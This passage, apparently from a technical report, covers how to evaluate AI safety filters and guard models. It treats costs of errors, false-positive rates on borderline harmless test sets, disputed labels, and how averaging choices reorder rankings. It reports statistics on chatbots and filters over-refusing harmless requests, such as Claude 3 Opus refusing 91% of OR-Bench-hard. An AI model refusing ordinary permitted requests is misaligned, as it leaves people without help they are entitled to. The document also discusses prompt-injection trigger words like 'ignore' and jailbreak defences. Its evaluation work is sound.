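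Estimating the base rate requires a hand-labelled random sample of real traffic. Twenty harmful messages in a sample of 2,000 give an estimate of 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.6% to 1.5%. The test set can keep its own mix, as NIST's does and as Ferrer (2022) recommends in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*.

Using the answer directly as the filter's threshold can be a mistake. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items reports probabilities that are right for that mix. In the worked example, it would report a probability of 90.8% for an item whose true chance of being harmful is 9.1%. A team that set the threshold at 9.1% would block 37% of harmless items, at a cost of 3,689 per 10,000 items, more than three times the cost of no filter. It is safer to calculate the expected cost at every threshold on labelled data, pick the threshold with the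 lowest cost, and confirm the choice on fresh data.

### Reporting a range when people disagree

In the biopsy example, the same man suffers from either error, so his own preference can determine K. With a safety filter, the person whose message is wrongly blocked and the person harmed by a missed attack are often different people, and the company running the filter may be neither. Disagreement about K is therefore normal, and the people involved may never agree on a single figure.

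Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to live with this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, counts the harmful items caught and subtracts the wrong blocks at their price:

net benefit = (harmful items blocked − harmless items blocked / K) / all items

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to the profit formula that Peirce published beside recall minus FPR in 1884. In the worked example at K = 10, the threshold with the lowest expected cost has a net benefit of 48 per 10,000 items, equivalent to catching 48 harmful items without blocking any harmless ones. The threshold that maximises net effectiveness has a net benefit of −15 per 10,000. Net benefit and expected cost always rank filters in the same order at the same K and base rate.

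A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of weights that a reasonable person might give a false positive. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues drew one for 740 men, about a quarter of whom had prostate cancer. The researchers judged that most men would want a biopsy once their risk of cancer reached some threshold between 10% and 40%. Across that range, following a statistical model had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy or giving none, so men with quite different thresholds could agree to use the model.

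Costs at several prices do the same job for the three thresholds, again per 10,000 items at a 1% base rate:

| Threshold that is best for | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 25 | K = 50 | K = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net effectiveness | 1,099 | 1,152 | 1,310 | 1,574 | 2,092 |
| Safetility | 665 | 753 | 1,017 | 1,457 | 2,320 |
| Expected cost at K = 10 | 334 | 519 | 1,074 | 1,998 | 3,808 |
| No filter | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 9,900 |

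Of these options, the strictest threshold is best for any K between about 2.4 and 22. Safetility's threshold is best from 22 to 67, and the net effectiveness threshold is best above 67. If one manager sets K at 5 and another at 20, they don't need to resolve the difference, because both should install the same filter. If they choose 10 and 50, the report should give the crossing point of 22, so they know to settle whether K is above or below it.

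Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend a model when it gives the most benefit across a range of reasonable preferences. Often no model does. In that case, Flores and colleagues suggest scores that average over many thresholds, such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes an adjustable score for cases where both the costs and the class balance are uncertain. An average gives a ranking, but it also assigns a weight to each price in the range, and the managers may dispute those weights too. Unlike an average, the table of costs keeps their disagreement visible.

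### The argument against ad hoc scores

Several recent papers recommend replacing the commonly used scores with expected cost or an equivalent. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, observes that accuracy and balanced accuracy are special cases of expected cost, with costs that the user did not choose. F1 is harder to defend. Ferrer shows that when two systems make the same total number of errors on the same data, F1 is higher for the one that flags more. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, a filter that catches every harmful item but wrongly blocks 250 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.80, while one that misses 250 harmful items and wrongly blocks none has an F1 of 0.67. An evaluator who thinks misses are worse can use expected cost and assign them a higher cost.

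Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by checking 32 measures for two properties. A model that reports the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the costs of errors properly. F1 is the only measure that lacks both properties. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that finding and lists a measure such as net benefit among the essentials to report. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues also start from the total cost of errors, and propose a measure called weighted accuracy, a name the spam researchers had used in 2000.

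These works differ on how to present the result. Ferrer prefers a normalised cost like NIST's, in which a useless filter scores 1, and criticises net benefit for lacking that reference point. Van Calster and colleagues report the contrary view that prevalence is part of how useful a model is, and that dividing it out makes the result harder to interpret. A safety team can report both, since either can be calculated from the other in one line of arithmetic.

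The serious objection to setting a price is that nobody knows the costs of errors. The treatment-positioning paper that traces net benefit to Peirce acknowledges that they are impossible to measure in most applications. But F1 and net effectiveness also have prices built in, and in the worked example the implicit price made the filter worse than having no filter.

### False alarms and the people who read them

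Expected cost assumes that the thousandth wrong block does as much harm as the first, which may not hold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a reason to doubt this assumption for systems that raise alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are correct. Cutting its recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. But with an FPR of one in a thousand, 98% of alarms are false even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

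There were no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Once operators stop trusting a detector, its recall overstates how many attacks they will act on.

All three thresholds in the worked example would fail this test if the detector flagged items for a reviewer. At the one with the lowest calculated cost, only 30% of flagged items are harmful. Raising that share to 50% requires a threshold of 2.6, which has an FPR of 0.47% and recall of 46% and raises the calculated cost from 519 to 586. That increase is small compared with the result of a reviewer ignoring every flag, which is the full cost of 1,000 plus the reviewer's salary. When reviewers can read only a fixed number of items a day, Flores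 and colleagues recommend a different kind of measure, such as the share of harmful items among the most suspicious ones they have time to read.

### Should recall come first?

Two evaluations from 2026 disagree about which error matters more. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 filters on 79,331 texts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. They ranked the filters by recall because missing harmful content "poses greater risk" than flagging safe content. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with a recall of 84.0%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 24.9% of the unsafe texts, and they call such filters dangerously conservative.

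Harsh and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but the rates can be calculated from the recall, precision and class sizes. They are about 46% for Qwen Guard and about 7% for GPT-OSS Safeguard. Qwen Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and much of its lead comes from the decision to count "controversial" as a block. If only "unsafe" counted, its recall would be 46.8% and its false-positive rate about 7%. Harsh and colleagues say the extra catches outweigh the extra false positives, but they do not say at what relative weighting this holds.

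The price can be worked out. At the published settings, these are the values of K for which each option is the cheapest of all:

| Cheapest option | 54.7% harmful (the test set) | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | below 0.12 | below 1.3 | below 15 |
| Qwen Guard, controversial texts let through | 0.12–0.66 | 1.3–7.2 | 15–79 |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 0.66–1.8 | 7.2–20 | 79–218 |
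| Qwen Guard, controversial texts blocked | 1.8–2.8 | 20–30 | 218–334 |
| Block everything | above 2.8 | above 30 | above 334 |

On the test set's own mix, the filter with the highest recall is the right choice if a miss is about twice as bad as a wrong block, which many people would accept. At a 1% base rate, a miss must be at least 218 times as bad to justify the same choice. The ratio can also be too high to justify using the filter. If a miss is 500 times as bad at that base rate, these numbers imply that the service should be shut down.

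The exact figures are uncertain. For several filters, the paper's error chart implies a higher FPR than its published precision does, and with the chart's numbers Qwen Guard would overtake Nemotron at a K of about 105 instead of 218. The safe texts also all come from one collection of web text, and about four in five are close to the toxicity cutoff. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false positives, which would make every filter worth using at a lower K. Ranking filters by recall alone would still be misleading, because a filter that blocked everything would come first.

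Recall should come first when a wrong flag does little harm. Suppose the detector from the worked example only sends flagged items to a slower, better check, so that a wrong flag does a hundredth of the harm of a wrong block. A miss, which was as harmful as ten wrong blocks, is then as harmful as 1,000 wrong flags. The threshold that minimizes total harm flags 37% of harmless items and catches 98.5% of harmful ones, assuming the second check clears nearly all the harmless items it receives.

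Litvak studies the opposite arrangement, in which nobody reviews blocked emails. Litvak calls a miss "a completed security failure", but claims that above some FPR an organisation will remove the agent, however much phishing it stops. An expected-cost calculation can include this by setting the agent's cost above that FPR to the cost of having no filter.

When a miss counted as much as 99 wrong blocks, the total loss in the worked example was lowest at an FPR of 10.6%, where it equaled 2,092 wrong blocks. If users reject the filter once the FPR reaches 5%, the team should run it just under 5%, where it catches 80% of harmful items and the loss is about 2,440. Going over the limit raises the loss to 9,900. A hard limit is right when misses are weighted so heavily that minimizing the loss alone would lead to more wrong blocks than users will accept.

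When misses are less harmful relative to wrong blocks, the limit has no effect. If a miss is as harmful as ten wrong blocks, total harm is lowest at an FPR of 1.5%. For this detector, Litvak's 10% limit would not affect the choice of threshold until a miss was as harmful as more than about 91 wrong blocks. A fixed limit also ignores the base rate, which is one reason Van Calster and colleagues object to rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity".

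## Choosing the harmless test cases

Expected cost, like every other combined score, takes a filter's FPR as given, but the published FPR depends on which harmless items the evaluator collected. The same filter might block almost no shipping notices, a few messages about passwords and half of a novelist's questions about poison. If none of the harmless test items looks like an attack, a filter that over-blocks badly in use can still get an FPR near zero, and no formula that combines this FPR with recall can correct the error.

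With Self-Reminder or RPO, two jailbreak defences that add safety text to the prompt, a model's refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that models with either defence refuse fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, models refuse 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO, compared with 12.2% with no defence. Safetility would lower RPO's score by almost nothing if false positives were measured on the ordinary questions, but by more than 99% if they were measured on XSTest.

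### The matching-domain shortcut

Litvak's tuned prompts have a low FPR largely because they check whether the link goes to the sender's own domain, as it does in 98.4% of the benchmark's legitimate emails. The sender-URL-match prompt instructs the model to decide mainly on that basis, and the other top-scoring prompts also rely on this check.

A rule that blocks every email whose link and sender have different domains could also benefit from this, without using a language model. It would wrongly block 16 of the 1,000 legitimate emails and miss the 73 phishing emails with matching domains. It would catch the other 927 phishing emails if their domains all differ, as Litvak's description suggests. Its Safetility would then be 85.9%, above Litvak's 85% cutoff for an attractive configuration.

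Real offices receive plenty of legitimate mail that breaks the rule, such as a calendar invitation with a Zoom link. Litvak's 100 extra emails of this kind were run with the sender-URL-match prompt. GPT-4o-mini's FPR on them was 72%, compared with 3.8% on the benchmark, and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 89%, compared with 1.1%.

The effect on a combined score depends on how much legitimate mail has mismatched domains. A rough estimate for GPT-4o-mini applies the 72% rate to that share, applies 3.8% to the rest and leaves recall at 93.7%:

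| Legitimate mail with mismatched domains | FPR | Net effectiveness | Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (the benchmark) | 3.8% | +90 | 87% |
| 10% | 10.6% | +83 | 37% |
| 20% | 17.4% | +76 | 5% |

The estimate is slightly too harsh, because the 3.8% already includes the benchmark's 16 mismatched emails. If GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of those emails too, its FPR on matched mail would be about 2.7%, and its Safetility in the 10% row would be 48%. The 72% is uncertain by about nine points either way, since it comes from only 100 synthetic emails.

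The change barely affects net effectiveness, although the agent may have become useless. If 1% of mail is phishing and missing one phishing email is as bad as wrongly blocking ten legitimate ones, GPT-4o-mini is worse than no filter once about 8% of legitimate mail has mismatched domains.

Litvak did not test the 100 emails with the prompt that gave Grok its highest Safetility score, 90.7%. That prompt instructs the model to block on any mismatch or uncertainty, so there is little reason to expect a better result.

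Litvak acknowledges that the low FPRs hold only for mail like the benchmark's, and calls links to other domains routine, but gives no figure for how common they are. A company can measure this in its own mail with a short script that compares the domains, and it doesn't need to label anything because nearly all of its mail is legitimate. Other features are worth checking in the same way. In the benchmark, 99.5% of legitimate emails greet the recipient personally and 99.6% mention earlier contact, so the published FPRs give little evidence of how often filters would flag legitimate emails that do neither.

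### One filter, eight false-positive rates

Oblakov and colleagues report enough detail on HiveTraceGuard-Pro to show how far one filter's FPR can move without any change to the filter or its threshold:

| Harmless items | FPR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian requests | 1.6% |
| Russian chatbot replies, development set | 4.3% |
| Russian requests and replies on sensitive topics | 8.2% |
| Russian requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% |
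| XSTest | 35.6% |
| Russian chatbot replies, reserved set | 56.3% |
| OR-Bench-hard, a set of borderline prompts | 60.7% |
| Russian replies from RTP-LX, a public toxicity benchmark | 92.1% |

The filter's recall on ordinary Russian requests is 95.9%, which gives a Safetility of 92%. With the false-positive rate from OR-Bench-hard, the same recall would give a Safetility of 0.01%.

Oblakov and colleagues used the development set of chatbot replies to decide which changes to keep, but used the reserved set only once, to test the finished filter. The reserved set has only 71 harmless replies, so the true rate of false positives there could be anywhere from 45% to 67%. At the low end, it is still about ten times the rate on the development set. The filter even blocked 22 of 40 replies in which the chatbot had refused the attacker's request.

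The whole gap can't be attributed to tuning, because the reserved replies were not only new to the team but also differ in style from the development replies, since they continue an attacker's role-play. Oblakov and colleagues consider that style a plausible cause of the gap. They treat the result as a stress test because the set is small and entirely Russian, and because they tested a filter from only one training run. Still, nobody could have predicted from the 4.3% that the FPR would be so high on another set of replies.

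Commercial filters' scores also vary with the choice of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.978 for Amazon's Bedrock filter on NoRobots, a set of everyday requests, and 0.112 on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection in which many prompts ask the model to play a role. If both sets contain only harmless prompts, as their description suggests, Bedrock blocked about 4% of the first set and about 94% of the second. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing filter, but Microsoft's Azure filter scored 0.995 on the second set, so it is possible for a filter to allow nearly all of those prompts.

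### How people build alarming but harmless sets

A random sample of ordinary prompts contains few that a model will wrongly refuse, so researchers write or select prompts to provoke the error. They usually call it over-refusal when a chatbot declines a harmless request and over-defence when a separate filter flags one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a standard example, "How to kill a python process", which is a programming question with a violent verb.

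XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 handwritten prompts that sound harmful but are not, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. It used Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turn each one into five harmless prompts that still sound harmful. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe, leaving 80,000. OR-Bench-hard is a subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models of the time refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8% and GPT-4o 6.7%.

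For prompt-injection detectors, the feature that triggers a false alarm is often a single word. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared how often each word occurs in injection attacks and in normal requests, then had a language model and three human reviewers narrow down the list. They used the remaining trigger words, such as "ignore", to build NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three trigger words. All four open-source detectors they tested had an FPR above 40% on this set.

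Newer filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the FPR of Granite, an IBM filter, rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rises from 0% to 3.5%. ShieldGemma, from Google, flags none of the items. A filter can also get a perfect result on harmless items because it doesn't check for this type of attack. Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject in Li and Liu's tests but was poor at catching real injections. An FPR from a set like this is useful only alongside recall on the attacks the set imitates.

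Images add another source of error, because a picture can change whether the words with it are harmless. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Multimodal Language Model Oversensitive to Safe Queries?*, collected 300 harmless queries that combine text and an image, and found refusal rates of up to 76% among 20 models. For models that generate images, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built a set of 4,600 alarming but harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. They found over-refusal in many categories and first tried to fix it by rewording the prompts, but this often changed what the user had asked for.

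If the harmful and harmless test cases share a topic, a filter cannot succeed just by recognising that topic. Oblakov and colleagues paired drug crime with pharmacology, for example, and fascist propaganda with the history of fascism. A filter that blocks every mention of drugs would have 100% recall and a 100% FPR on the drugs pair. HiveTraceGuard-Pro blocked none of the harmless requests in the drugs pair, 10.9% in the fascism pair and 24.5% in the weapons pair. Its training data contained pairs built the same way, so it might do worse on pairs from another team.

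Today's chatbots answer nearly all the prompts in the older text sets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six production models, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and describes the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated". Separate filters do much worse. The 35 that Oblakov and colleagues tested have a median FPR of 10.0% on XSTest and 58.3% on OR-Bench-hard. A chatbot can give a careful answer to a borderline question, whereas a filter can only pass or block it, and many filters are far smaller models. A team that adds a filter to a current chatbot may therefore bring back over-refusal that the chatbot's developer had removed.

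### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues found that, among 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with images. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on image and text together and also found that gains in safety often came with more refusals of harmless queries. They suspect that some models have learned to refuse at certain cues instead of working out what the user wants.

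A combined score will not reveal over-refusal if the harmless prompts are easy. Claude 3 Opus refused 98.1% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and GPT-4 Turbo refused 96.5%. If both had refused almost nothing in an easy harmless set, their net effectiveness (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones) would be about +98 and +97, with Claude ahead. On the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard, Claude refused 91.0% and GPT-4 Turbo refused 12.7%, so the scores are +7 and +84.

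The correlation holds across the group of models, but individual models can depart from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2024 version and GPT-4 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 37.9% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 3.5%. Extra caution also increases refusals of harmless prompts more in some models than in others. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. The same instruction would therefore lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's net effectiveness and raise Mistral Large's.

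### Sets that are too hard

A harmless set of only borderline cases misleads in the other direction. Cui and colleagues chose the prompts in OR-Bench-hard because models had refused them, so the models used to select them were bound to have high refusal rates. They warn in a footnote that this amplifies the results and that the full set of 80,000 prompts is a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set. Even the full set contains only prompts written to provoke refusals, so neither figure estimates how often the model would have refused an ordinary user.

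The selection also makes it harder to compare older and newer models. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard subset and Llama 3.1 70B only 3.0%. Much of that improvement is probably real, but a model released after the selection has an advantage over the models whose refusals determined which test cases were selected.

Borderline cases should be weighted by their share of real traffic. Suppose a filter has HiveTraceGuard-Pro's FPR of 1.6% on ordinary requests and 60.7% on hard borderline ones. On a service where one harmless request in a hundred is a hard one, the overall FPR is 2.2%. It rises to 4.6% if the share is one in twenty, as it might be on a service for security researchers or crime writers. An evaluator who tested only the hard prompts would reject the filter for both services. Testing only ordinary requests would hide the difference between them.

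A low overall FPR can hide serious harm to a small group. In the one-in-a-hundred case, the filter blocks more than half of the requests from people with borderline questions, but these blocks barely raise the overall FPR. This is a good reason to publish the borderline FPR separately, even if such requests are rare.

### Disputed labels

People also disagree about which borderline items are harmless. OpenAI's guidelines give the example of a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them. OpenAI wants its models to answer, although the answer would help a shoplifter equally well. A company with a stricter policy would count the same question as harmful, so blocking it would raise the FPR under OpenAI's policy and recall under the stricter one.

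Jordan's main experiment used 60 questions of a different kind, such as which British funeral provider is least honest with bereaved families. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 sol answered 58.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 3.7% of the time. No test can settle whether Opus 4.8 over-refuses, because that depends on whether a chatbot should name a real firm without evidence.

Ordinary labelling errors matter too. Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert labels and found that it passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Assuming that a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, they estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. Out of 80,000 prompts, that is 1,440, more than the whole hard subset contains. Models refuse harmful prompts much more often than harmless ones, so selecting the prompts that models refuse will tend to collect the mislabelled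 ones. The error rate in OR-Bench-hard could therefore be well above 1.8%.

The choice of judges also affects which prompts count as harmless. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it as overly conservative because it often disagreed with the others. They later cite its strictness as a judge to support their finding that Claude 3 over-refuses. The finding may be right, but the argument is partly circular, since a model that disagrees with the judges about which prompts are harmless will refuse more of the prompts they call harmless.

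Mislabelled items penalise the better filter. If a share e of the supposedly harmless items are in fact harmful, then:

measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × recall on the mislabelled items

If 5% of the items in a harmless set are actually harmful, a filter with a true FPR of 2% that catches 90% of those mislabelled items will have a measured FPR of 6.4%. A filter with the same true FPR that catches only half of them will have a measured FPR of 4.4%, so the filter that is better at spotting harm appears to over-block more. On RTP-LX's Russian replies, the median FPR of the 35 filters is 90.5%. With a median that high, the labels need checking before anyone concludes that the filters over-block.

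Human labels are not fully reliable either. Oblakov and colleagues collect agreement figures that other teams published for their own moderation datasets. In one dataset, labellers agreed about 74% of the time. In another, their kappa was between 0.55 and 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These datasets include many clear cases, so agreement on borderline items alone is probably lower.

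Testing a chatbot also requires deciding whether each reply counts as a refusal. Jordan used two language models as judges. They agreed on at least 96.8% of replies to the opinion questions, but for three of the six models tested, they agreed on only 85% to 88% of replies to borderline benchmark prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that judge models can inherit safety biases from their training, and that measured over-refusal depends heavily on the judge and the mix of prompts.

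### Three sets, each with its own FPR

An evaluation of a safety filter should include harmless examples from ordinary traffic, borderline cases and unfamiliar sources, and should give a separate FPR for each, measured at the same threshold as the recall.

The ordinary set should be a random sample of the items the filter will process in use. It needs to be large, because a useful filter blocks very little of it. If a filter blocks none of 3,000 harmless items, its true FPR is probably below 0.1%, whereas blocking none of 100 is compatible with an FPR of 3%. When harmful items are rare, reviewers can estimate the FPR by checking only the blocked items and dividing the number of wrong blocks by the size of the whole sample.

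A few hundred borderline cases can be enough, since the FPR on them is usually high enough to measure with that many. They should match the kinds of harm that the filter looks for, and each should preferably be paired with a harmful case. For an email agent, that means genuine password reset emails, urgent requests from a manager and links to other companies' sites, each paired with a phishing email that imitates it. Two people should independently label every item against a written policy. If they disagree on an item, the evaluator should exclude it from the FPR and report how many items were excluded this way.

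Someone outside the development team should collect the unfamiliar set from a department, language or message format that the developers did not use. The team should run the filter on this set once, after finalizing the filter and its threshold. If they change the filter because of the result, the set becomes development data, and they need a new one to test the next version.

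## Averaging over datasets, models and kinds of harm

An evaluator who tests filters on several harmless datasets and several kinds of attack gets a large table of rates. Most published results reduce that table to one figure per filter, which requires deciding what to average, in what order and with which mean. Those decisions can move a filter several places up or down a ranking.

### Averaging before or after scoring

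Suppose two models run with the same prompt. Both catch 70% of phishing emails, but one blocks none of the legitimate email and the other blocks 60% of it. Their average rates are 70% recall and 30% FPR, and the Safetility calculated from those averages is 0.2% (with τ at 10%). If the evaluator scores each model separately, the first gets 49% and the second almost zero, so the average score is 24.5%.

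The balanced prompt in Litvak's benchmark has exactly these average rates, and its listed Safetility is 0.2%. For each of the other five core prompts, applying the formula to the average recall and FPR also gives the listed score. Each listed score is therefore that of a hypothetical model with average rates, which can be far from the average score of the 11 real models.

Litvak's table of models averages each model's rates over the six prompts before scoring. Both tables summarise the same 66 combinations of model and prompt, yet they leave very different impressions:

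| Method | Safetility |
|---|---|
| Average all the rates, then score once | 0.09% |
| Score each prompt's average rates, then average the six scores | 0.18% |
| Score each model's average rates, then average the 11 scores | 3.1% |

Two Gemini models with FPRs near 10% supply more than nine-tenths of the last figure.

Averaging the rates across models before computing the score can hide a usable filter. With the prompt that warns of attacker-registered domains, the FPR ranges from 2.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.9% on DeepSeek, with a mean of 34.6%. At that mean, Safetility would be only 0.2% even with perfect recall. But GPT-4o-mini scores 66.8% with this prompt, so the average of the 11 scores is at least 6%.

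Net effectiveness doesn't have this problem because it is a subtraction. The two models in the example average +40 whichever step comes first. Expected cost also avoids the problem, as long as the base rate and the weight given to a miss stay fixed.

With a curved score such as Safetility, whether to average or score first depends on what the average is for. A company installs one model, so it needs each model's own score rather than an average over models. But a single filter usually handles a mixture of traffic, so for datasets it makes sense to average the rates first, weighting each dataset by its share of the expected traffic, and then compute the score once from the averages.

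### Three means with three winners

Suppose three invented filters have these scores on three datasets:

| Filter | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 100%, 10% | 70% | 46% | 25% |
| B | 90%, 80%, 30% | 67% | 60% | 53% |
| C | 58%, 58%, 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, and the harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A different filter ranks first under each mean.

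The arithmetic mean hides A's near-total failure on the third dataset behind its two perfect scores. The harmonic mean gives too much weight to the weakest result and hides most of the variation in the others. If B's best score rose from 90% to 100%, its harmonic mean would rise by only one point. The geometric mean lies between the other two, but it depends on ratios, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. A single score of zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero.

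### How the 35-filter ranking works

For each of 44 datasets, Oblakov and colleagues take the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR, or use the one available value if the dataset has only harmful or only harmless items. They then take the harmonic mean of the datasets within each of 19 groups, and the geometric mean of the 19 results. HiveTrace, which uses the same method for its leaderboard, explains that the harmonic mean within a group stops easy datasets from hiding a poor result.

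The construction pushes one-sided filters towards zero. A filter that blocks everything scores zero in every group that includes harmless items, and so zero overall. Seven of the 35 filters score below 0.01 overall, including several detectors built for prompt injection. The overall score is a harsh measure of such specialised tools, which may do their own job well.

Between the extremes, the ranking favours recall, because seven of the 19 groups contain no harmless items and so contribute only recall. Suppose a filter has 80% recall and a 20% FPR on every dataset, and each of the other 12 groups tests both rates. If the team lowers the threshold until recall is 88% and the FPR is 33%, the overall score rises from 80.0% to 80.3%, although net effectiveness falls from +60 to +55.

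The ranking also depends on which groups are included. Oblakov and colleagues built three of the 19 themselves and used them during development. Their filter, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, scores 0.743 and ranks third over all 19 groups, but scores 0.715 and ranks fifth over the 16 public ones. They publish both results and warn that the filter's lead of 0.0012 over fourth place in the 19-group ranking is too small to be stable.

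Changing only the last mean reorders the filters just as much. The published group scores for seven filters give:

| Filter | Arithmetic | Geometric (published) | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.810 | 0.764 | 0.671 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.717 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.669 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.758 | 0.738 | 0.713 |
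| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.586 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.620 |

Among these seven, HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks sixth by the arithmetic mean, third by the geometric mean and second by the harmonic mean. Qwen3Guard ranks second by the arithmetic mean, sixth by the geometric mean and last by the harmonic mean.

Much of this movement comes from one group, the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX, where Qwen3Guard scores 0.108 and HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 0.326. Without that group, Qwen3Guard would rank second among the seven by geometric mean, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro would rank sixth.

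RTP-LX is poorly suited to having so much influence on the overall score, because the labels on its Russian replies are doubtful and its English set has only 26 harmless replies. Suppose a filter with an overall score of 0.743 catches every harmful reply in that English set, lets through 2 of the 26 harmless ones, and scores 80% on each of the group's other three datasets. Letting through one more harmless reply would raise its overall score to 0.752, an increase seven times the gap between third and fourth place.

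### Averaging F1 across datasets

F1 is harder to average because it depends on each dataset's base rate. In 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, compared filters in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of them. Its headline figure is the average F1 on three datasets, weighted equally so that the largest doesn't dominate. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are harmful, compared with 44% in XSTest (the third dataset is WildGuardTest). A filter with the same recall and FPR on both gets very different scores:

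| Filter | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 5% FPR | 70% | 92% |
| 90% recall, 10% FPR | 56% | 89% |
| Blocks everything | 13% | 62% |

Raising FPR by five points lowers F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat but by only 3 on XSTest. XSTest is in the suite to expose over-blocking, but over-blocking there barely affects the headline score. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where errors come from. It plots recall against the share of safe content allowed and advises readers to choose according to which error does their product more harm, and readers who choose this way have little use for the headline ranking.

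The alternative is to pool all the items and calculate F1 once. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do this in *Gate AI* for a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, using 12,111 items from 16 public datasets. The share of harmful items in the pool then depends on the size of each dataset. Their pool is about 73% harmful, so a filter that blocks everything would get an F1 of 84.4%. They also report the plain average of F1 over datasets and treat a large gap between the two scores as a warning. But their average leaves out datasets that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so false positives on the harmless ones lower only the pooled F1. *RePolicy* also reports a pooled F1 alongside its average.

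Even on a single dataset, F1 depends on how the results of separate tests are combined. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, split 1,504 texts into four parts and tested a classifier on each part after training it on the other three. Across the four tests, the classifier found 14 of the 15 target texts and wrongly flagged 19 others. Pooling the counts gives an F1 of 58%, averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%, and calculating F1 from average precision and average recall gives 73%.

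In their simulations, only pooling came close to the true F1. Averaging the F1 scores favours classifiers that produce more false positives, because a classifier that flags few items scores zero on any part where it flags none. Pooling suits their simulations because all the parts come from one source, but safety benchmarks come from many sources, and their relative sizes don't reflect the mix of real traffic.

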